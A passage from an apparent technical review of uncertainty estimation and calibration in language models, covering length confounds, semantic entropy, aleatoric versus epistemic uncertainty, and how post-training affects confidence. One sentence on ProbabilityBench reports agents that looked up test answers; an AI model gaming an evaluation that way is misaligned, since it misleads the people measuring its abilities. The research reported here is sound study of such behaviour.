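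Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of judging correctness. Using answer length as the uncertainty score was competitive when word overlap determined correctness, but came last when another language model judged the answers. The language model's judgments also agreed best with human ratings of 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues prove that errors in judging correctness bias AUROC if they correlate with the uncertainty score, whereas independent errors only push it towards 0.5 without favouring any method.

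Averaging entropy over the tokens does not fully remove the effect of length. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that the average token entropy of Llama 3.1 8B fell as its outputs got longer. This trend was misleading in translation, where quality hardly depended on length. They correct for it by fitting a straight line to entropy against length and scoring each answer by how far its entropy is above or below the line.

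Length can also signal error, because hard problems often need long solutions. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length alone reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one set of mathematics problems. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" reached 0.807 on another set, but only 0.474 after removing the effect of length. For mathematics and summaries, Vashurin and colleagues add the trend between length and quality back into the score. Estimating that trend requires answers of known quality.

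A simpler check is to calculate AUROC among answers of similar length. *UMAS* (2026), a study of systems with several cooperating models, sorted answers into four length groups, and the AUROC of length alone fell from 0.66 to 0.56. It may have stayed above 0.5 because lengths still vary within each group. In *U-Space* (2026), the AUROC of length alone was 0.69 without a length control and 0.52 with one. Once length was controlled, three uncertainty methods that take more computation did worse than plain predictive entropy in all but one of nine comparisons, and semantic entropy beat it by only 0.001 on average.

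The effect does not always appear. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found no consistent dependence of uncertainty scores on length, even on a dataset where the share of answers with invented content rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest fifth. The AUROC of length alone is easy to compute, so it makes a good baseline for any uncertainty score on whole answers.

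## Check whether high entropy means error or choice

In the highest bin of the ten-bin example, the model misses 81% of the tokens. Some of those misses may not be mistakes, because many contexts have several good continuations and the reference text contains only one. If ten words are equally likely to come next, even a perfect model has 3.3 bits of entropy and misses nine times out of ten.

Even better calibration measurements can't show whether high entropy means error or choice. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two tokens at 2,000 positions. At 1,000 of them, the writer could use "big" or "large", and uses each half the time. At the other 1,000, the next token is the last digit of a birth year, and the model gives 3 and 8 equal probability. In both groups the entropy is 1 bit, the implied error is 50%, and the observed error is about 50%. The model is calibrated on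 both groups, and ranking positions by entropy can't separate them. But training could remove only the birth-year errors.

### Uncertainty in the text and missing knowledge

Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from the text itself and epistemic when it comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has practically one right continuation, so a model that is uncertain there lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, so a larger model would be uncertain too.

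The expected log loss at a position is the sum of the same two parts:

expected log loss = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

Here p is the model's distribution and p\* is the true one, meaning how often each token would follow if the same context were continued many times. H(p\*) is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The KL divergence is the average of log₂(p\*/p) over tokens drawn from p\*, and it is the part of the loss that a better model could avoid. The sum is 1 + 0 bits for "big" and "large", and 0 + 1 bits for the birth years.

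A reference text normally continues each context only once, so p\* is unknown. Every method for separating the two parts therefore needs a substitute for p\*.

### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Ahdritz and colleagues ran small and large models from Meta's LLaMA family on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended. They picked out tokens where the small model had 2 to 3 bits of entropy. If the large model's entropy was close to zero at the same token, they counted the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge. If the large model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits, they counted that uncertainty as part of the text.

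They then trained a linear classifier to predict these labels from the small model's internal state alone. They balanced the two classes and matched them on the preceding token, so that the classifier couldn't just learn, for example, that entropy is high after a full stop.

| Small and large model | Test text | AUROC of classifier | AUROC of small model's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.54 |
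| LLaMA 7B and 65B | Wikipedia | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | Code | 0.79 | |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | European Parliament | 0.81 | |

The classifier was trained only on Wikipedia, so its results on code and parliamentary debates suggest that it learned more than the quirks of one kind of text. The 0.54 is weaker evidence against entropy than it appears, because all these tokens had nearly the same entropy by design, so a threshold could do little to separate them. Over all tokens, the entropies of the small and large models were strongly correlated.

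The test was also easier than real use, because it left out tokens where the large model's entropy was neither high nor low. With a single boundary at 1 bit, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

A second method used a larger model only to check the results. It put one of the small model's own candidates into the prompt as a hint, repeated the context, and measured the entropy again. The idea was that a model copies the hint when it lacks knowledge and ignores it when the text allows several continuations. For LLaMA 7B, judged against the 30B model, this gave an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for plain entropy. The method failed on the Pythia models, where the AUROC was 0.53 or 0.54.

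The design's main weakness is that the large model has gaps too. If neither model has learned a fact, the design labels the resulting uncertainty as uncertainty in the text. The models date from 2023. A current model would have fewer gaps, but it would be suitable only if it had not memorised the test text.

Anyone with a stored token table can use the same idea without training a classifier. If a larger model shares the vocabulary, they can run it on the same text and compare the two models' average surprisals in each bin. Suppose the small model averages 6.6 bits in the highest bin and the larger one 5.8 bits. No model can have an expected loss below H(p\*), so, apart from sampling noise, at least 0.8 bits of the small model's loss was avoidable. The remaining 5.8 bits could be due to choice, or to knowledge that both models lack.

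### Semantic entropy removes differences of wording

Some of the choice in a text is only between wordings. For whole answers, semantic entropy removes this part. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, set out the calculation:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Multiply the token probabilities in each answer to get the answer's probability, and rescale these so that they add up to 1 over the sample.
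3. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
4. Add up the probabilities in each group, and compute the entropy over the groups.

Suppose five sampled answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" have these rescaled probabilities:

| Answer | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.375 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 0.225 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.15 | Canberra |
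| Sydney | 0.1875 | Sydney |
| It's Sydney | 0.0625 | Sydney |

The entropy over the five wordings is 2.13 bits. Grouping them by meaning gives Canberra a probability of 0.75 and Sydney 0.25, which lowers the entropy to 0.81 bits. The other 1.32 bits come from the choice between wordings with the same meaning, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", which doesn't affect whether the answer is correct.

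The remaining entropy is over different meanings, and several meanings can be right. If we ask for one component of the fire triangle, heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct, so a model that names each a third of the time has a semantic entropy of 1.58 bits without ever being wrong. Semantic entropy can also be low when the model is wrong, because all the sampled answers may make the same mistake. Since it applies to whole answers, it can't correct a table of token deciles.

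### Questions with several right answers

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) tests how such measures perform when several answers are right. It takes two existing question sets and estimates the true answer distribution for each question from how often the relevant facts appear together in English Wikipedia. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The resulting sets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. For comparison, the paper uses TriviaQA, a quiz set it treats as having one right answer per question.

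With p\*, they could compute the KL divergence for each question and check whether uncertainty scores ranked the questions correctly. The table shows the results for semantic entropy with four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. As with AUROC, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
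| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

As the models grow, semantic entropy works better on TriviaQA and worse on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often doesn't know any of the answers, so its high entropy reflects missing knowledge. A large model is more likely to know them all, and then its entropy mostly reflects the choice between them. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the measures did worse than chance.

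Classifiers trained on the models' internal states did little better. The linear ones scored between 0.56 and 0.65 on the two ambiguous sets. These scores are far below those of Ahdritz and colleagues, but the task was harder because the classifier had to predict the size of the KL divergence for a whole answer before the model had written any of it.

When only one answer is right, entropy and missing knowledge rise together. The KL divergence, which measures the missing knowledge, is then the surprisal of the right answer. If entropy is high, no answer can have a high probability, including the right one, so the divergence must be large. At low entropy the divergence is small unless the model is confidently wrong, which can't happen often if its average loss is low.

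This link disappears when there are several right answers. For any prediction over K answers, the divergence is 0 if the true distribution equals the prediction. If the only right answer is the one to which the model gives the lowest probability, that probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least log₂ K. The prediction is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the prediction can distinguish them. Comparing "big" and "large" with the birth years is the simplest example, with K = 2.

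The proof is solid, but the measured collapse depends partly on how Tomov and colleagues define missing knowledge. By their counts, a model asked to name a princess in *Frozen* should say Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33%. A model that says Elsa 99% of the time diverges from that split by about 1.3 bits, although both answers are right. Someone who only wants to avoid wrong answers wouldn't count this divergence as a failure.

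In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) used a definition closer to that purpose: they counted any valid answer as correct. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one asked for any one of several right answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one was too vague to answer without asking for clarification. They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models and scored each measure by how much accuracy improved when the most uncertain answers were removed first. A score of 1 means the best possible order, and 0 means a random one.

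| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Model's reported confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 measures got worse when several answers were right. If a model knows eight desert animals and names each equally often, every answer has a probability of 1/8 and a surprisal of 3 bits, which looks like ignorance. Still, a score of 0.405 is well above random, so entropy keeps much of its value for catching wrong answers, even though it is nearly useless for ordering the MAQA\* questions by KL divergence. Grouping answers by meaning hardly helped in either case.

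Vague questions had the opposite effect. The models usually answered just one interpretation, with less uncertainty than on questions they got wrong. Low entropy on a vague question means only that the model favored one interpretation. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes methods that generate several clarified versions of a question and measure how much the answers vary between them. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) lists three datasets with ambiguity labels for testing such methods, including one that pairs each interpretation of a question with its own database query. But clarification doesn't help with the question about desert animals, which is already clear.

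Estimates of p\* from Wikipedia or a larger model will always be open to dispute. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating the world that the text describes. One of its invented memos describes a paper under peer review, leaves out some of the facts that determine whether it is accepted, and has an exact acceptance probability of 0.860. Even a perfect forecaster would be wrong about 14% of such papers. Scoring predictions against the exact probabilities also exposes cheating. Agents that looked up the test answers got every recorded outcome right, but their accuracy under the true probabilities was lower than a perfect forecaster's. However, the memos are artificial and the questions have only two possible answers, so the method does not give a p\* for ordinary prose.

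### Forking tokens

In a model's written reasoning, high entropy often marks a decision about what to do next. In their data from mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues found that the words with the highest average entropy were ones that turn an argument or start a new step, such as "wait", "however", "thus", "suppose" and "because". Word endings, fragments of code and pieces of formulas had the lowest averages. They call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens.

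Two experiments support this. One changed the temperature separately for the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy and for the rest. Lowering it for the high-entropy tokens hurt the results much more than lowering it for the others. Raising it for the high-entropy tokens did far less harm than raising it for the others, where it could make the model write nonsense.

In the other, they trained models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems but let only the highest-entropy fifth of tokens affect the updates. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B then scored 56.7%, compared with 45.6% when all tokens counted. Qwen3-8B gained less than a point. Training on only the other four fifths gave much worse results.

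The choices at these positions affect whether the solution is correct, and not every branch is a good one. "However" and "thus" may both be good English after the same sentence while only one of them leads to a correct proof. A top-1 error at a fork shows that the model's top choice differs from the reference text, but whether that choice was wrong only becomes clear later in the solution.

High entropy doesn't always mark a meaningful choice either. Yu and colleagues give the example of the filler "umm", which has high entropy but little meaning. When they inserted noise tokens into training text, 55% of the noise tokens were among the 10% of tokens that an entropy-based method weighted most heavily, compared with 26% for their own rank-based measure.

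In ordinary text, the highest-entropy bins will contain a mixture of forks, synonyms, filler and real gaps in knowledge, and reading a sample helps to estimate the proportions. In the ten-bin example, the highest bin has 8,100 misses. We could draw 200 of them from different documents and ask two people whether the model's most probable token would also have been acceptable. If it was unacceptable in 60 cases, about 30% of the misses are real mistakes, give or take 6 points. That would be roughly 2,400 mistakes among the bin's 10,000 tokens, an error rate of 24% rather than the 81% in the table.

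## Compare base models with post-trained models

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then usually post-train it on example answers, human preferences or automatic rewards, so that it follows instructions or solves problems. Base models are mostly well calibrated, and post-training often makes them overconfident, so a calibration result for one version of a model may not hold for the other.

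### Why minimising log loss calibrates a model

In the earlier example, a model that gave its favourite token a probability of 0.7 and was right 60% of the time could lower its log loss by giving 0.6 instead. Nakkiran and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. Take all predictions with confidence c, multiply the favourite's probability by e^t, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. Starting from t = 0, the average loss in nats changes at the rate

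d(loss)/dt = c − accuracy

In the example, the rate is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so a slightly negative t lowers the loss. The rate is zero only where confidence equals accuracy, so a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction based on its confidence alone can lower its loss.

Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more than ECE does. In the lowest bin of the ten-bin example, the implied error is 0.1% and the observed error is 0.8%. If every token in that bin has a confidence of 0.999, lowering it to 0.992 reduces log loss by 0.014 bits per token. Correcting an equally large gap in the middle of the range, 50% against 50.7%, reduces it by only 0.00014 bits. But the lowest bin holds a tenth of the tokens, so correcting it reduces log loss over the whole text by only 0.0014 bits out of about 2, and training could still leave the gap uncorrected.

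Image classifiers are also trained to minimise log loss, yet some are badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to when training stops. Developers of image classifiers care about accuracy and often keep training after the loss on new images has begun to rise, whereas developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises.

### From tokens to meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues wanted to explain calibration over the meanings of whole answers, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Their argument has three steps, and only the first has a full proof:

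1. Calibration over meanings is equivalent to the absence of any loss-reducing correction of the kind above, applied to all wordings of the most likely meaning at once. They prove this, including a version for approximate calibration.
2. Pretraining finds every such correction that is easy for the model to learn. This is an assumption, supported by an earlier proof of a similar but weaker claim.
3. The correction is easy to learn if the model can predict, before and while it writes, how likely its answer is to have a given meaning. They prove that a small circuit could then compute the corrected probabilities, but not that training would find that circuit.

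The third step is easy for single tokens, because the model's output already contains the confidence that needs correcting. It is harder for whole answers, because the model has to adjust the probabilities for its first word based on what the full answer is likely to be.

The theorem also requires the loss to be minimal on the text used to test calibration. A model trained on both news and chemistry could be overconfident on one and underconfident on the other, but if it can easily tell them apart, it can lower its loss by correcting its confidence on each separately. This argument is weaker for unusual text, and Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect a model to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

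They tested the theory on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples and asked for a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning. They sampled 50 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the 50 answers as the model's confidence, and counted the answer as correct if that group matched the reference.

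Across more than 650 evaluations, the results mostly followed the theory:

| Version and answer style | Expected to be calibrated? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer or sentence | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, step-by-step reasoning | No | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Post-trained, any style | No | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated even with fewer than a billion parameters, and their calibration did not depend noticeably on size. The same models became underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up well under 100% of the samples.

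To test the third step, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, which answers a Qwen2.5 base model would give. Where the add-on predicted the distribution of answers well, the base model was usually calibrated. The add-on did poorly on step-by-step reasoning, where a model usually can't predict its answer before working through the problem.

These results are good evidence that base models are roughly calibrated in the middle of the confidence range, but weaker evidence about very confident answers. With 50 samples, confidence changes in steps of 2 percentage points, and the calibration measure smooths over a width of 0.05. Both are too coarse to distinguish an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.8%.

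### A calibrated model must still make errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a base model will produce false statements even if its training text contains none. They relate writing true statements to the task of telling true statements from false ones:

error rate ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the chance that a statement drawn from the model is false. V is the set of plausible true statements, and E is the set of plausible false ones. The classification test is half training statements and half random false statements. A statement counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Miscalibration, δ, is the difference between the share of training text above that threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

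Suppose the model accepts 30% of all false statements and rejects 20% of the training statements, so its classification error is 25%. Each accepted false statement has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 30% of the model's output. If δ is 0, another 20% of the output must be at or below the threshold, as in the training text. True statements in this range can make up at most |V|/|E| of the total output, because there are only |V| true statements and each one here has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 20% must be false, so the total error rate is at least 50% minus |V|/|E|.

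Birthdays are the main example. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect errors on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method of using the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

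The exact theorem subtracts two small terms as well as δ. For a 20% share, the guaranteed error rate is about 19% with a billion training examples, but only about 8% with a million. The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be stated in only one way, and that test questions are distributed like the training questions. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher where the training data contain mistakes.

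These unavoidable errors can occur at high entropy. A calibrated model that has no information about someone's birthday should spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, which gives 8.5 bits of entropy over the month and day together. Any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't explain errors at low entropy.

It also doesn't apply to every useful system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions correctly and say "I don't know" to everything else. The program would make no errors, but it would not be calibrated to ordinary text, because people rarely answer that way.

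Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, and find that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid errors. If a model still produces statements absent from its training data, then with high probability some will be false, whether or not the model is calibrated. Calibration therefore seems less like the cause of the errors than one reason a model produces new statements at all.

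The result assumes that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. These assumptions are reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, because a model that has never seen "417 + 268 = 685" may still be able to calculate it. The framework also counts a statement as true only if it can occur in the source text, so we can learn little from it about models that reach new conclusions by reasoning.

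### Why post-training can raise confidence without reducing error

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers and still minimises log loss, so the calibration argument can still apply. Reinforcement learning has a different objective. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4, and on questions like this its favourite is right 60% of the time. Log loss is lowest at these probabilities. But if training gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected score is

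0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Always giving the most probable answer raises the expected reward to 0.60. The best policy under this reward therefore has zero entropy and is still wrong 40% of the time. Many training methods also penalise large departures from the base model, which limits the effect but does not remove the incentive to lower entropy.

Test scores create a similar incentive. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

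Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models fits this explanation. They tested the Mistral base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. DPO doesn't minimise log loss on the right answer, so the theory doesn't predict that a model will be calibrated after DPO.

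### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. OpenAI gave the model multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning and used the probability of the answer letter as its confidence. The base model was well calibrated, but the post-trained model was clearly less so. Kalai and colleagues reprint the charts as evidence for their argument. The charts cover only one model, and outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI has not released the base version.

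Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, extended the comparison to open-weight models from several companies. They looked at the probabilities the models gave to the letters A to D on four sets of questions, from general knowledge to graduate-level science. Most instruction-tuned models, with the exception of Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter whether they were right or wrong.

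Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, differed by developer. In OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, the probabilities collapsed onto one letter, as they did in the instruction-tuned models. The tested DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models spread their probabilities more widely and were calibrated about as well as their base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they can't test it because the companies don't disclose enough about how they trained the models. Reinforcement learning can damage calibration, but we can't tell whether it has just from knowing that a model is a reasoning model.

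They also warn that a collapsed model can have a low ECE if its nearly constant confidence happens to match its accuracy. They think such a model has lost the information needed to rank its answers, and that no later correction can restore it. That may go too far, because confidences of 0.999 and 0.99999 look identical on a calibration chart but correspond to log-odds of 6.9 and 11.5, and their order could still be informative. Only a ranking measure computed before rounding can show whether it is for a particular model.

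The same study found that agreement among ten sampled answers was well calibrated even after long reasoning. This seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues, who found poor calibration when models reasoned through mathematics, but the methods differ. Müller and colleagues had models judge each multiple-choice option separately, and one of their summary measures was the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. That correlation can be perfect even if confidence is 20 percentage points too low in every bin.

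### Does the ranking survive?

*The Alignment Tax* argues that post-training compresses entropy into a narrow range, which ruins calibration but preserves the ranking of right and wrong answers. Its main evidence is the refitting result mentioned earlier, in which the ECE of average token entropy fell from 0.182 to 0.021, while the AUROC was 0.599. The data were 790 TruthfulQA answers from Qwen3-14B, and another language model judged 45.4% of them wrong.

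The 0.021 is less impressive than it looks because refitting mostly adjusted the score to match the average error rate. The Brier score after refitting was 0.247, barely better than the 0.248 from predicting a 45.4% chance of error for every answer. The starting value of 0.182 also depends on how the paper converted entropy into a probability.

The paper doesn't give the base model's AUROC on comparable answers, so we can't tell whether entropy ranks errors as well after post-training as before. It does show that a Mistral model's average entropy fell from 1.70 bits for the base model to 1.52 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.12 after DPO. These averages use only the ten most likely tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, and each model wrote its own answers.

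Even for the post-trained model, the ranking on TruthfulQA is fragile. Other runs on the same questions gave AUROCs of 0.520 and 0.490. In half of the 24 question categories, wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than right ones. On GSM8K, average entropy did better, at 0.706, but answer length alone reached 0.849.

Across other studies of post-trained models, uncertainty measures range from separating right and wrong answers well to barely separating them. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested token margin, normally the gap between the two highest token probabilities, on 200 TriviaQA questions per model. *Think Just Enough* (2025) measured entropy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found averages of 0.242 for right answers and 0.255 for wrong ones. If both groups follow bell curves, the reported difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55.

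| Source | Model and questions | Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does the Ranking Hold?* | Qwen2.5 3B, TriviaQA | Token margin | 0.89 |
| *Does the Ranking Hold?* | Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | Token margin | 0.72 |
| *The Alignment Tax* | Qwen3 14B, GSM8K | Average entropy | 0.71 |
| *The Alignment Tax* | Qwen3 14B, TruthfulQA | Average entropy | 0.49–0.60 |
| *Think Just Enough* | Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA Diamond | Entropy | about 0.55 |

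The 95% interval for the Llama 3.2 result runs from 0.57 to 0.84, so the estimate from 200 questions is not very precise. The results in the table also come from different models, questions and signals, so we can't attribute the differences between them to training.

Further training can even reverse the relationship between confidence and correctness. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) measured the share of tokens in each answer with above-average log-probability. In two reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, this share correlated positively with correctness (0.25 to 0.31). After supervised fine-tuning to imitate other solutions, the correlation fell to about −0.5, and the sign changed in all four settings. The fine-tuned models tended to be more confident in their wrong answers, apparently because some fell into repetitive loops in which each next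 token was easy to predict.

This result complicates the idea that log loss is safe for calibration and that reinforcement learning harms it. Log loss encourages calibration on the example solutions, but a model stuck in a repetitive loop is predicting text quite unlike them.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found another possible reversal. It fitted a score that combined six signals to pick out right answers. The log-probability of the answer tokens had a negative weight in all four reasoning models and a positive one in three of four other models. Switching on reasoning in one 8-billion-parameter model changed the weight from 0.129 to −0.176. A weight in a combined score is weaker evidence than an AUROC because it also depends on the other five signals. The paper also found that the entropy of the answer tokens was not a stable signal, since a clear split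 between model families disappeared when all five datasets were pooled.

Ranking therefore survives post-training for some models on some questions, but it isn't safe to assume that it will. Testing this requires running the base and post-trained versions on the same reference text and comparing AUROC as well as calibration.

### Refitting after post-training

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which uses the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on examples with known answers. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.98 on legal questions with two possible answers but is right only 90% of the time. A temperature of 1.77 lowers its confidence to 0.90. If the model is right 96% of the time at the same confidence on medical questions, the correct temperature is 1.22, and using 1.77 would make it underconfident on those questions.

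In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat this dependence on the domain as the method's main weakness. They instead change the model itself, with training that raises entropy while still requiring a low log loss on the right answers. They report good calibration on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, with the clearest advantage on domains not used for fitting. Raising entropy helps only while the model is overconfident, and raising it further makes the model underconfident.

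Another approach is to have the base model score the post-trained model's answers, since the base model was already calibrated. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this with five Qwen3 models and their base versions. On every dataset, the base models' scores did worse than agreement among sampled answers, whether or not the reasoning was included. This is probably because the long solutions were unlike the text on which the base model was calibrated.

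Outsiders usually can't compare a closed model before and after post-training, because they would need the base version and token probabilities, which commercial interfaces restrict. Results from open-weight models vary too much between developers to substitute for this comparison. Users can still sample a closed model's answers repeatedly and compare agreement with accuracy, but this measures the calibration of its answers, not its token entropy.

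## Search the low-entropy bins for errors

Someone who checks tokens from the highest entropy downwards will find most of the errors but never reach the ones at the bottom of the list. In the ten-bin example, the five lowest-entropy bins contain 80, 150, 400, 1,000 and 2,000 errors. These 3,630 errors are about 12% of the 31,130 in the whole text, and a filter that accepts the lower half of the tokens by entropy misses all of them.

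Most of these errors are expected, since the model's confidence implies 3,180 errors in the lower half. The lowest bin has eight times as many errors as the model's confidence implies, but only 0.3% of all errors. Its errors still matter because an entropy filter accepts its tokens first.

### How a model becomes certain of something wrong

Training can lead a model to put nearly all its probability on the wrong token in at least three ways.

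A false claim may be common in the training text. Suppose that 98 of every 100 texts about the memory of goldfish say it lasts "three seconds", and the other two say "several months", which is closer to the truth. A model that has learned these proportions gives the false claim a probability of 0.98, with an entropy of 0.14 bits. It is perfectly calibrated on text like its training text, where "three" comes next 98% of the time. Only a test against the facts, or against a more accurate reference text, would expose the error.

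The model may also apply a memorised pattern to the wrong case. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) gives an example from PopQA, a question set built from templates such as "What is X's occupation?" For obscure people, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes repeatedly gave a common answer, such as "politician", with high confidence. If that answer is right for 95 people out of 100 and the model can't distinguish the other five from them, a confidence of 0.95 is calibrated over the whole group, even though the answer would be wrong every time on a test made up of the five exceptions.

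Finally, post-training can lower entropy without correcting errors. Rewarding only right answers can favour zero entropy, as in the earlier Canberra and Sydney example, so mistakes that the base model made at almost 1 bit can end up in the lowest bins.

Refitting the temperature can partly undo the sharpening, but it can't distinguish the false goldfish claim from a true statement found in 98% of texts, because both would get the same probabilities.

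### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Missing knowledge does not explain all confident errors. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for questions that a model normally answers correctly but gets wrong, with high certainty, when the prompt changes slightly. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and proceeded as follows:

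1. They asked each question six times, taking the most likely token at every step once and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 five times. They kept the questions that the model consistently answered correctly, requiring an exact match.
2. They asked these questions again in one of two settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, Alice asks and Bob answers during a test that they only need to pass, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
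3. They collected the wrong answers and removed synonyms and near matches, which cut their number by 10% to 45%.
4. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and by semantic entropy.

The threshold for each measure was the one that best separated wrong answers from an equal number of right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were on the certain side of the threshold. The models came from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 did no better than the 9-billion-parameter one.

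Some of these tests set a low threshold for calling an answer "certain". For the base Mistral model in the child setting, the threshold was a first-token probability of 0.5, and about 20% of the wrong answers exceeded it. A distribution whose top probability is 0.5 has at least 1 bit of entropy, which would put it around the fifth bin of the ten-bin example. The instruction-tuned Mistral is a clearer case of confident errors, since about 20% of its wrong answers had a probability of 0.9 or more. The prompts were meant to induce mistakes, so these percentages don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

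Some questions seem prone to confident errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by first-token probability, 27% of the questions with a confident error in either setting had one in both. Random selections of the same number of wrong answers overlapped by about 4%. A list of the questions known to produce confident errors is therefore worth keeping for later tests.

A method that reduces errors on average may not reduce those in the low-entropy bins. *HACK* (2025) found that some methods for reducing false answers do well overall but fail disproportionately when the model is certain and has the right answer available.

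However, entropy isn't always low when the right answer is available to the model. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* tested Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of the instruction-tuned models' false answers, the right answer already had substantial probability, and this share rose with model size. If the right answer has probability 0.3 and a wrong one 0.7, the entropy over the two is 0.88 bits. An entropy filter can catch errors like this, but not a wrong answer with probability 0.99.

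### When every sampled answer is the same

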